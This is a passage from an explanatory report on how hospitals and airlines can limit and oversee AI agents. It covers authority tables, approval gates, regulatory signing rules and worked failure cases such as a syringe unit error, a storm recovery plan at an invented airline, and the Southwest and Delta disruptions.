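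Substitution needs two rows because the possible harm varies widely. A different brand of glove may inconvenience nurses, but the same drug in a vial of twice the strength can lead to a fatal overdose. Clinicians therefore write the approved list in advance, and it contains no medicines. Each month a pharmacist also compares the substitutions at the three hospitals, because a fault like the one at the packaging site is almost impossible to see in a single request.

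Blocking and releasing a recalled batch carry different risks. A needless block does little harm if the wards have other batches, while a delay in blocking could let a nurse give a contaminated drug. If the block would leave any ward with less than two days' stock, the agent may only alert the pharmacist, who has to handle the recall and find a replacement at the same time. Staff still have to collect any vials in ward cupboards, because a block in the stock system doesn't remove them.

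*Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) recommends that each agent have a named owner and a list of the actions it may take with and without approval. The table expands on this recommendation. Tillbrook's working copy adds the owners and expiry dates.

### Twenty days, 250 days and 58 years

Tillbrook requires 3,000 decisions with no harmful error before it moves a class from step 3 to step 4, the same standard Eastmere uses. Meeting that standard shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 decisions are harmful.

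| Decisions | How often | Time to reach 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reorders | 150 a day | 20 days |
| Substitutions | 12 a day | 250 days |
| Allocations in a shortage | 1 a week | About 58 years |

Twenty days is too short. At 150 reorders a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 55 harmful errors a year, compared with about 15 at Eastmere. The number of decisions cancels out of the calculation:

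upper bound on harmful errors a year = 3 ÷ length of the clean trial in years

Tillbrook needs 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 years, or 73 days, to bring the bound down to 15, however many orders it places each day. Those 73 days could still miss the winter flu season, so Tillbrook also replays last winter's orders.

The 250-day estimate is optimistic because only substitutions on the approved list can reach step 4. If nine of the 12 daily substitutions are on the list, the trial takes 333 days, and the vendor will probably have changed the model by then. Approving nine a day at four minutes each takes 36 minutes, so Tillbrook may reasonably leave this class at step 3 and put the effort elsewhere. Recalls are too rare for a live trial, but the FDA publishes its recall notices, so Tillbrook can test the agent on thousands of old ones.

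### Why a shortage is not only a purchasing problem

The 58 years hardly matter for allocations, because counting errors requires agreement on what an error is. Two careful people can divide a scarce drug differently without either being wrong.

Suppose Tillbrook has 60 doses of a chemotherapy drug for the week, and its doctors have requested 90, one for each patient. For 40 of the patients the drug is part of a treatment that could cure them. For the other 50 it may add some months of life.

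| Hospital | Doses requested | Patients who could be cured | Share in proportion to requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 45 | 10 | 30 |
| Central | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| South | 15 | 15 | 10 |

Under the allocation in the last column, five patients at South would miss a treatment that could cure them, while North would have 20 doses left for patients it cannot cure. A purchasing department would probably still consider this allocation fair, since each hospital gets two-thirds of what it requested. A clinician has to judge which patients could be cured, and whether any could safely wait a week or take another drug, because stock figures don't show this.

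If the committee treats the 40 first, it has 20 doses left for 50 people. It could favour those who would gain the most time, those who have no other treatment or those already partway through a course, or it could draw lots. Medical facts inform that choice but don't settle it. Somebody also has to explain the decision to the patients who get no doses, and reconsider it if a doctor points out a mistake.

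Committees can be inconsistent, and a doctor from North may favour North. To address both problems, a conventional program can apply the committee's written criteria consistently, with the patients' names and hospitals hidden, while people still choose the criteria. Tillbrook's committee has a pharmacist, a doctor from each hospital, a nurse and someone trained in medical ethics. It agrees on its criteria before it sees any of the agent's options, so that the first option on the screen doesn't influence its choice. The agent can still help by finding the 11 doses in ward cupboards, checking their expiry dates and working out in a minute what each criterion would mean for each hospital.

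### Tracing medicines in the United States

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires companies to trace prescription medicines electronically, package by package, from the manufacturer to the pharmacy. The act covers hospital pharmacies because it counts them as "dispensers".

The duties are now in force for most of the supply chain. According to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, small dispensers are exempt from some of them until 27 November 2027. A dispenser is small if the company that owns it had no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians on 27 November 2026. Tillbrook has 90, so it has to comply or request a waiver, and FDA expects it to keep working towards compliance while the request is pending. The exemption exists because small pharmacies lack the money and computer systems to exchange package-level data, as Pharmaceutical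 Commerce (2026) reports.

Even exempt pharmacies have duties that affect an agent. LSPedia's *DSCSA Small Dispenser Exemption 2027* (2026), a vendor's summary, lists several: buying only from authorised trading partners, keeping tracing records for six years, and answering regulators' requests within two business days. An agent that found a cheaper seller online during a shortage could break the first rule with one order, so only people can add suppliers. Tillbrook must also link each order in the agent's log to the packages that arrived, and its reconstruction drills include a mock request from a regulator.

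Pharmacies must also quarantine and investigate suspect medicines. If a medicine proves illegitimate, they must notify FDA and the companies they bought it from or sold it to, according to FDA's *Protect Your Patients*. The agent may collect the batch numbers and draft the notice. Only a pharmacist may decide that a suspect medicine is genuine, because a mistake would put a counterfeit back on the shelf.

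### Who may sign

The FDA's main rule on electronic records and signatures, Part 11, dates from 1997. It applies to records that other FDA rules require, such as a manufacturer's production records, so most of Tillbrook's purchase orders are outside it. Systems under the rule need a time-stamped audit trail, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. A signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval, and only one person may use it. That is a good standard for Tillbrook's approvals too, because if an agent logs in as a pharmacist, no approval under that name is evidence that the pharmacist gave it.

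Orders for controlled drugs have a stricter rule. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) requires a signed order for drugs in Schedules I and II, such as morphine and fentanyl. The hospital can authorise employees to sign by giving them power of attorney. Since 20 March 2026, only the registered individual, a partner or a corporate officer may grant or revoke this power, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Updates Who Can Sign for Ordering Schedule I and II Drugs*. Someone who only signed the hospital's latest registration application can no longer do so, so Tillbrook should check who granted its existing powers of attorney.

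Hospitals can order on paper or electronically. DEA's *CSOS Enrollment* explains that each person who signs electronic orders must enrol in the agency's ordering system, and that the signer may be a pharmacist, a technician or a purchaser, depending on state rules. The signer uses a digital certificate because, according to DEA's rule on electronic orders, it shows who signed, prevents the signer from later denying it, and reveals any change to the order. All three depend on the certificate staying with its owner. If Tillbrook stored a pharmacist's certificate where the agent could use it, the signature would prove only that some software had placed the order.

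The agent therefore proposes a quantity, and a person checks it against the stock in the drug safe and signs. When that person leaves, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the hospital to report it within six hours. The hospital must also keep a list of everyone with signing power. Few hospitals could report a change to an agent that quickly, and Tillbrook would benefit from applying the same deadline to its registry of agents.

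### European rules for medicine manufacturers

The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) applies to companies that make medicines, including foreign ones that export to the EU. It affects hospitals mainly through their suppliers. Its Annex 11 covers computerised systems, and the 2011 version still applies, according to Scilife, a software vendor. A revision is under way, and GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that it attracted about 2,900 comments.

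The July 2025 draft of Annex 22, a proposed new annex on AI, covers only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Drapeau points out that the draft never uses the word "agent", but an agent built on a language model is generative and falls under the same exclusion.

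The exclusion may not last. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in the summer of 2026 on whether safeguards could make such models acceptable. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's inspectors' group, told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafters would consider judging AI by its impact on the product instead of by the type of model. That would be an improvement, because a language model that drafts a training leaflet shares little besides its technology with one that releases a batch.

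*The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a target of the end of 2026 for sending the final texts of both annexes to the European Commission. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and the Commission would have to adopt the final text.

Two of the draft's ideas would suit a hospital now. If a company tests a model less because a person checks its output, it has to monitor that person's consistency "like any other manual process". And a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau doubts that most companies have ever measured the error rate of their human process, but Tillbrook can measure its buyers' error rate during shadow running, as Eastmere did.

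### An order for ten syringes

Nurses use syringes filled with saline to clear intravenous lines. One ward at North uses 100 a day and reorders 600 when 300 are left. The syringes come in boxes of 60, at $30 a box.

One weekend a technician merges the three hospitals' item files, which record how Tillbrook buys each product. For these syringes, the order unit changes from "box" to "each", but the file still lists 60 syringes per unit. On Monday morning the ward has 300 left. The agent has to order 600, so it divides by 60 and orders ten units. The supplier reads "ten each" and sends ten syringes, for $5. Routine reorders have reached step 4 by now, but a buyer still approves this one because the ward is new to the system.

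| Control | What happens | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Role check | The product, supplier and ward are all permitted | No |
| Quantity limit, 300 to 900 syringes | The gateway multiplies ten by 60 and gets 600 | No |
| Spending cap | $5 is far below it | No |
| Buyer's approval | The screen shows 600 syringes from the usual supplier | Only if it also shows the price |
| Price check | 600 syringes for $5 is less than a cent each, instead of 50 cents | Yes, on Monday |
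| Delivery scan on Tuesday | Ten units ordered, ten delivered | No |
| Review of 15 of Monday's 150 orders | A 10% chance of picking this one, and the reviewer would see 600 | Almost certainly not |
| Shelf count on Tuesday night | 110 syringes on the shelf, 700 in the stock system | Yes |

The quantity limit, the approval screen, the delivery scan and the review all rely on the same item file, so an error in that file is almost certain to get past all four. If the four were independent and each caught 60% of errors, only about 1 in 40 errors would get through. Eastmere's gateway stopped the order for five drums because it took the container size from the supplier's catalogue, whereas Tillbrook's relies on a file that its own staff can get wrong. The price and the shelf count work as checks because they don't come from that file.

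Without those two checks, the ward has ten syringes left at the end of Wednesday and runs out before dawn on Thursday. The stock system shows 600, so it doesn't reorder. The nurses can draw saline from vials by hand, which is slower and makes contamination more likely, or borrow from the next ward. But the next ward uses the same item file and may be about to run out too. The warehouse therefore keeps an emergency stock that the agent can't use or include in its calculations.

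Each order's entry in the audit trail records the version of the item file, so once someone finds the cause, a buyer can list every product whose unit changed in the merge. If there are 40, the duty manager suspends the agent's authority for those 40 and buyers reorder them by phone, starting with the ones patients can't do without. Afterwards Tillbrook adds a rule that when someone changes a product's unit or pack size, the agent can't order it again until a storekeeper has opened a pack and counted the contents.

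A conventional reordering program would have made the same mistake because it would have read the same file. An agent that also read the supplier's confirmation, "10 each, $5.00", might have noticed something was wrong and asked a buyer.

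## Case: an airline's operations centre

An airline's operations centre manages the day's flights. Aircraft controllers decide which aircraft flies each route, crew schedulers assign pilots and cabin crew, maintenance controllers track defects, and dispatchers plan each flight and follow it until it lands. Alaska Airlines operates about 1,500 flights on a typical day, and its dispatchers guide most of them from one floor of an office building near Seattle's airport (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*).

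During a storm, an airline's operations centre may have only minutes to make a decision, whereas a hospital buyer can usually take an hour over a difficult order. By law, only people with particular qualifications can make some of the centre's decisions.

### Decisions that US law reserves for people

In the United States, the captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the dispatcher must also monitor the flight, send the crew safety information, and cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it can't continue safely. The Code's *Responsibility for dispatch release* requires both to sign the release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight is safe. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight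 but "may not delegate his authority to dispatch".

An agent can therefore collect the weather, fuel and route information for a flight release, but a dispatcher still has to decide whether to approve it. The rule doesn't specify how much the dispatcher must check first, so an airline could meet the legal requirement for a signature even if its dispatchers hurriedly sign whatever the agent prepares.

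FAA guidance on operational control also refers to a recommendation that US accident investigators made after the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which killed 88 people in 2000. The investigators wanted the FAA to tell airlines not to suggest that crews continue a flight for the sake of the schedule. A mechanical failure caused the crash, but the advice applies directly to agents, because an agent meant to reduce delays could easily send a crew such a suggestion. It therefore shouldn't be able to message pilots in flight.

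The law also limits how long pilots may be on duty. The limit depends on when they start and how many flights they make. These are some of the limits for crews without extra pilots, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Duty Period*:

| Start of duty | Two flights | Four flights | Six flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 5:00 to 5:59 a.m. | 12 hours | 12 hours | 11 hours |
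| 7:00 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 hours | 13 hours | 12 hours |
| 5:00 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 hours | 11 hours | 9 hours |

Adding flights can therefore shorten the permitted day. A pilot who starts at 7 a.m. with two flights must finish by 9 p.m., or by 8 p.m. if the airline adds two more. Other rules limit flying hours and require rest. Pilots must also declare themselves fit before each flight, since someone who slept badly can be within every limit and still be too tired to fly.

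According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight duty period extensions*, the captain and the airline may extend the duty period by up to two hours if something unforeseen happens before take-off. A pilot can have only one extension of more than 30 minutes before the next long rest. Under the FAA's *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026), inspectors treat an airline's failure to foresee a storm as within its control if it simply didn't check the weather reports. They treat an extension the same way if the airline could have avoided it by changing the crew and chose not to. In either case, the airline has 30 days to take corrective action. If an extension is long enough to need a report, the airline must file one within ten days.

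An agent's log could decide such a case. If the log shows that the agent read a storm forecast at 6 a.m. and nobody changed the crew's schedule, the airline will struggle to argue that the delay was beyond its control. An agent also shouldn't include extensions in its plans, because an extension planned in the morning is hardly a response to something unforeseen.

*Airworthiness release or aircraft log entry* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) requires an airline or its contractor to prepare an airworthiness release or an entry in the aircraft's log before the aircraft can fly after maintenance. An authorised, certificated mechanic or repairman must sign the release or entry to certify, among other things, that no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy. An AI agent may find a free slot in the hangar, but it should not have permission to write to the log.

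### What airline agents do in late 2026

On 6 October, the aviation software company Jeppesen ForeFlight announced its first three agents for airline operations, which Ryan (2026) describes in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*. Trip Trading helps crew members exchange trips, and Target Mastery helps planners build crew schedules. When a disruption affects aircraft or crews, Augmented Ops Control compares possible responses and can take account of fatigue, reserve crews, cost and connections.

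All three agents give recommendations, with the reasons and information behind them, and people act on them. The company was still looking for airlines to join a development phase, with a wider release expected in early 2027, so the announcement doesn't show that any airline depends on these agents. Its chief executive said that operators could adopt the platform at their own "level of automation". An airline that wants an agent to stay advisory should therefore enforce that in its own systems rather than rely on the product's current design.

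AI has gone further in dealing with passengers. According to PYMNTS's *Airlines Turn to AI to Manage Disruptions*, American Airlines has a tool that can process thousands of disrupted itineraries at once, identifying passengers who may miss a connection and giving them other routes. American is also testing an algorithm that decides whether a departing plane can wait briefly for late passengers. Delta's assistant offers passengers a new flight or ground transport before a problem gets worse. These tools mostly produce offers that a passenger can decline, which makes them safer than a tool that reassigns pilots.

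PYMNTS's *As Storm Grounds Flights, Airlines Turn to AI to Handle Disruptions Better* reports that Air France-KLM, Emirates and United use AI within their core operations to speed up decisions such as which flights to cut, though the software doesn't necessarily make those decisions alone. Much of the software for recovering from disruptions is conventional optimisation, which searches a huge number of combinations for the cheapest one that satisfies fixed rules. In CAPA's *Major US airlines use our network recovery solver software*, a GE Aerospace data scientist says that major US airlines use the company's network recovery solver.

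An agent could help connect these systems. Oliver Wyman's *Airlines need more than new tech to cut disruption impacts* explains that airlines have traditionally optimised the recovery of aircraft, crews, passengers and maintenance separately. As a result, a plan that recovers the aircraft cheaply can be terrible for the crews. But connecting the systems also lets one mistake spread through all of them.

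The public already suspects AI when flights stop. After a ground stop in November 2026, WSOC-TV's *Expert shuts down concerns about airports using AI following recent airline issues* (2026) reported that AI played no part in it and is mainly a planning tool with no direct control over aircraft.

### EASA's levels and the FAA's approach

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into four levels by how it shares work with people. EASA (2026) set out these levels in a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. The illustrative examples in the last column are not EASA's.

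| Level | What the AI does | Example in an operations centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting old delay records |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand or decide | Suggesting a recovery plan |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Rebooking passengers while staff supervise |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Reassigning crews at night with nobody watching |

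Jeppesen ForeFlight's agents seem to belong at level 1. Level 2 is too broad to use in an authority table, because oversight could mean approving an action beforehand or only being able to interrupt it. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person can realistically do what is expected of them during abnormal operations.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation. Rules for Level 3 AI are further behind. EASA (2026) published a concept paper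 on Level 3 in June and took comments until 12 August.

EASA wrote the first proposal in response to the EU AI Act, to support the fields of aviation that the Act names, mainly airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. Specific rules for operations centres will therefore probably come later. European rules don't generally give dispatchers the joint legal responsibility they have in the United States, although EASA has proposed minimum qualifications for staff who do similar work.

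An airline can already use EASA's principle that a tool may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A separate program can verify that a crew plan stays within the legal hours, but verifying that the plan is good is much harder.

The US regulator, the FAA, relies more on its existing rules. In a 2024 roadmap on AI safety, it favoured an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses, and distinguished AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. The rules on dispatch, duty hours and maintenance apply whatever software prepares the work. US airlines must also have a safety management system and analyse the hazards of new systems before introducing them. This requirement should cover an agent that reassigns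 crews.

The American rules make it clearer who is responsible for a flight, while EASA's proposals are more detailed about the evidence AI needs. An airline would benefit from using both, because a named dispatcher cannot make up for an untested agent during a storm.

### A storm over the hub

Ashgrove Air, an invented American airline, has its hub in St. Louis. One day, thunderstorms close the airport from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. Some incoming flights divert to other cities, departing passengers miss their connections, and crews use up their permitted hours while they wait. At 4:30 p.m. the airport confirms that it will reopen at 5, so Ashgrove has half an hour to agree on a plan for the evening.

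Its authority table uses Eastmere's scores, with a night of widespread cancellations in place of an interrupted water supply.

| Action class | Worst score | Step now (ceiling) | Limits | Who approves or decides | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger rebooking | 2 | 4 (4) | Only flights in the approved plan; passengers can change it or choose a refund | Nobody beforehand; staff review a sample | Airport and phone staff |
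| Hotel vouchers | 2 | 4 (4) | Listed hotels, one per booking, 600 rooms a night | Nobody beforehand; staff review a sample | Staff with printed vouchers |
| Aircraft swaps | 3 | 3 (3) | Maintenance system confirms that the aircraft can fly the route | Duty controller, as part of a whole plan | Controllers swap by hand and cancel more flights |
| Crew reassignment, with at least an hour to spare | 3 | 3 (3) | Legality software accepts every crew member's hours | Crew scheduler, as part of a whole plan | Schedulers with a separate legality program |
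| Any other crew reassignment | 4 | 2 (2) | Suggestions only, never using extensions | Crew scheduler; the captain must also agree to an extension | Reserve crew, or cancellation |
| Flight release | 4 | 2 (2) | Collects information for the release | Dispatcher and captain, who both sign | Dispatcher plans the flight without the agent |

Crew reassignment needs two rows because of fatigue. Legal limits can't guarantee that pilots are rested, but a one-hour margin keeps an ordinary delay from pushing them over the limit. The remaining risk should then be close to that of a normal schedule, and any pilot who is fatigued can still refuse without penalty.

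The agent has to wait until the controller approves the plan before rebooking passengers. Otherwise it could move 150 passengers to an evening flight that is then cancelled under the plan, and by then other people might have taken the remaining seats on other flights. Staff rebook children travelling alone and passengers who need medical equipment, because the next available seat may not suit them.

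The limit of 600 rooms matters even though one voucher costs little. If the agent misread a list of delayed flights as cancelled ones, it could book every hotel room near the airport and leave none for the passengers who needed them.

### Ninety swaps in half an hour

An aircraft swap assigns a different aircraft to a flight. The agent's plan for the evening contains 90 swaps, and a controller needs two minutes to review each one properly:

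90 × 2 minutes = 180 minutes

180 ÷ 30 = 6 controllers

Ashgrove has two controllers on duty. Even if six controllers divided the swaps among them, each would see only 15, and one could approve a swap that makes sense only if another controller refuses a different swap. Ashgrove therefore asks one person to approve a whole recovery plan, because the swaps have to fit together.

Plan-level approval also lets the controller weigh cancelled flights against stranded passengers, a more important decision than which aircraft goes to Tulsa. One plan might cancel nine flights and leave 400 people away from home overnight, while another cancels 12 but leaves only 250 away. That choice would be hard to see in a list of 90 swaps.

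But a good total can hide a bad swap. If each swap independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in the plan is:

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%

A controller who approves such a plan from its totals alone is more likely than not to approve a mistake. The totals may also hide a pattern. An agent that minimises the number of delayed passengers might cancel the last flight to the same small town in every storm, because that flight carries the fewest people.

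Ashgrove's screen therefore shows the totals and highlights the riskiest swaps, such as those that affect the last flight of the day, an aircraft with an unrepaired defect, or a crew close to its limit. If conventional software flags 12 swaps, reviewing them takes 24 minutes, which leaves six minutes for comparing plans. The other 78 get no individual review and, at the same error rate, would contain about 0.8 mistakes on average. Ashgrove can accept this only if the flags catch most of the harmful mistakes, so it has to test the flags as well as the agent. It also keeps a monthly count of cancellations by town.

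Approval of a plan can go out of date before Ashgrove finishes carrying it out, so the gateway makes the swaps in three groups of 30, by departure time, and checks the position of every aircraft and crew before each group. If an aircraft breaks down at 6 p.m., the gateway stops the swaps that depend on it and returns them to the controller.

Live evidence about these plans builds up slowly because the 90 swaps in each plan share the same forecast and data. If Ashgrove has 15 such storms a year, the agent makes 1,350 swaps in them. With a correlation of only 0.1, Eastmere's correction for shared causes reduces these to about 136 independent decisions a year. Reaching the 900 that Eastmere requires before an agent may act after approval would take more than six years, so Ashgrove needs to replay storms from its records. The replays need to include the crew positions as staff knew them at the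 time, even where those were wrong.

### Checking crews before anyone sees the plan

Each swap can affect two pilots, and each pilot has at least six limits: duty and flying hours for the day, rest beforehand, and weekly, monthly and yearly totals. For 90 swaps that comes to:

90 × 2 × 6 = 1,080 checks

A person who spent ten seconds on each would need three hours, and that excludes the cabin crew. The rules are exact, so a conventional program can apply them in seconds and more reliably than a language model.

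The program should check the plan before the controller sees it. An illegal plan may look better than any legal one because it uses hours that the crews can't legally work. A controller who sees it first may spend several of the 30 minutes trying to fix it, or press a tired captain to accept an extension. Ashgrove's program rejects the plan and returns the reason to the agent, which can try again. The duty limits are public, unlike the purchasing limits at Eastmere, so explaining the rejection gives the agent no dangerous knowledge.

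Like Eastmere's purchasing system, the program must not rely on the agent's figures, so it takes each pilot's starting time from the crew system. It must also check the rest of the day for every crew the plan affects, even if the plan is only a small swap.

### A sensible swap that strands a crew

A 5:30 p.m. flight from St. Louis to Tulsa has 150 passengers, but its aircraft was diverted and can't leave St. Louis until 7 p.m. Another aircraft is ready at the gate for a 5:45 p.m. flight to Omaha with 60 passengers. The agent swaps the two aircraft, so the Tulsa flight leaves on time and the Omaha flight leaves at 7 p.m., 75 minutes late.

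| | Passengers delayed | Delay | Total passenger delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 150 to Tulsa | 90 minutes | 13,500 minutes |
| Swap | 60 to Omaha | 75 minutes | 4,500 minutes |

The swap saves 9,000 minutes, and the crews of both flights stay within their hours. But a third crew is waiting in Omaha to fly the aircraft back with 130 passengers. These pilots started at 8:30 a.m. and this is their third flight, so their limit is 13 hours and they must finish by 9:30 p.m. On the original schedule they would land at 9:00. Now the aircraft reaches Omaha at 8:15, needs 45 minutes on the ground, and wouldn't get back to St. Louis until 10:15.

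A 45-minute extension might be legal, but the storm had been forecast since morning, and the captain could refuse. Without the extension, Ashgrove has to cancel the return flight. If its 130 passengers get home 12 hours late, they lose a total of 93,600 minutes, about ten times what the swap saved.

A legality check of the whole evening finds that the Omaha crew would exceed its limit, which a check of only the two swapped flights would have missed. But if the agent then cancels the return flight, every crew is legal again, so the plan passes even though the Omaha crew can't be in St. Louis for its 7 a.m. flight the next day.

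Ashgrove therefore runs a second check on where everyone will be in the morning:

shortfall in a city = crews needed for its first flights − rested crews in that city

It calculates this separately for each city. Suppose St. Louis needs 30 crews, Omaha two and Tulsa two, and Ashgrove has 34 rested crews in these cities. The total is right, but St. Louis has only 29, one too few, and Omaha has three. The check sends the plan back, or shows the controller the missing crew if the agent can't find a better plan.

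The aircraft need a similar check. An aircraft with an unrepaired defect may be allowed to fly only some routes, and one without ETOPS approval can't take over a long flight across an ocean. The maintenance system has to supply these restrictions, because an aircraft of the right size at the right gate can look like a perfect replacement even when it isn't allowed to fly the route.

### Southwest in 2022 and Delta in 2024

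Two real disruptions show what can happen when an airline loses track of its crews. No AI agent caused either of them.

In December 2022, a severe winter storm disrupted most US airlines. The others largely recovered within days, but Southwest's problems got worse. Its crew-scheduling software couldn't keep up with the number of late changes, so staff had to match crews to flights by hand. Crew members waited on the phone, some for hours, to report where they were or ask where to go. By the time a scheduler found a crew for a flight, the crew might have reached its legal limit on working hours or the flight might have been cancelled. The US Department of Transportation later counted 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers, and fined the airline $140 million.

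The scheduling software was only one cause of the cancellations. Southwest's improvement plan also emphasised equipment and staffing for winter weather, while its pilots' union said it had warned about the scheduling systems for years. Both explanations can be right, since the weather caused the first cancellations and the airline's difficulty in reassigning crews led to more.

Delta's disruption began on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta had enough crews, but its crew-tracking system had fallen so far behind that the system took days to catch up after the computers restarted. Delta sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike and Microsoft pointed out that other airlines hit by the same update recovered much faster, and suggested that Delta's own technology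 was partly responsible.

An agent would not necessarily have helped either airline. If its crew positions were wrong, it could have produced a complete plan that passed every legality check but that no crew could fly. Ashgrove's gateway therefore blocks a crew plan if more than 2% of the crews have not confirmed their position within the past hour. Crews can confirm by text message through a service that doesn't depend on the main crew system.

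Agents might be more useful for collecting the information. Southwest's schedulers could answer only a limited number of calls at once, while an agent could have contacted thousands of crew members and recorded where they were and when they started work. A wrong entry could still cause trouble, so each crew member should confirm their own. The agent wouldn't need permission to reassign anybody.

The Southwest disruption also shows why a manual fallback can fail even with trained and willing staff. Suppose Ashgrove loses its agent and its scheduling software, and has ten crew schedulers who need 15 minutes to reassign a crew:

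10 schedulers × 4 crews an hour = 40 crews an hour

If the storm leaves 120 crews in the wrong place and nothing else goes wrong, the schedulers can reassign them all in three hours. If further delays add another 50 crews an hour, the backlog grows by ten an hour and the schedulers never catch up. Even working 25% faster would only keep the backlog from growing.

The airline has to reduce the number of new problems instead, by cancelling flights it might have been able to operate. Southwest eventually did this, flying only about a third of its schedule for several days while it moved crews and aircraft back into position. Managers understandably put off this decision, because the cancellations are certain but may not lead to a recovery. Ashgrove therefore sets the threshold beforehand. If more than 40 crews an hour need new assignments for two hours in a row and the software is still down,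 the duty manager cuts the schedule until the schedulers can keep up, starting with flights whose passengers have another way to travel that day.
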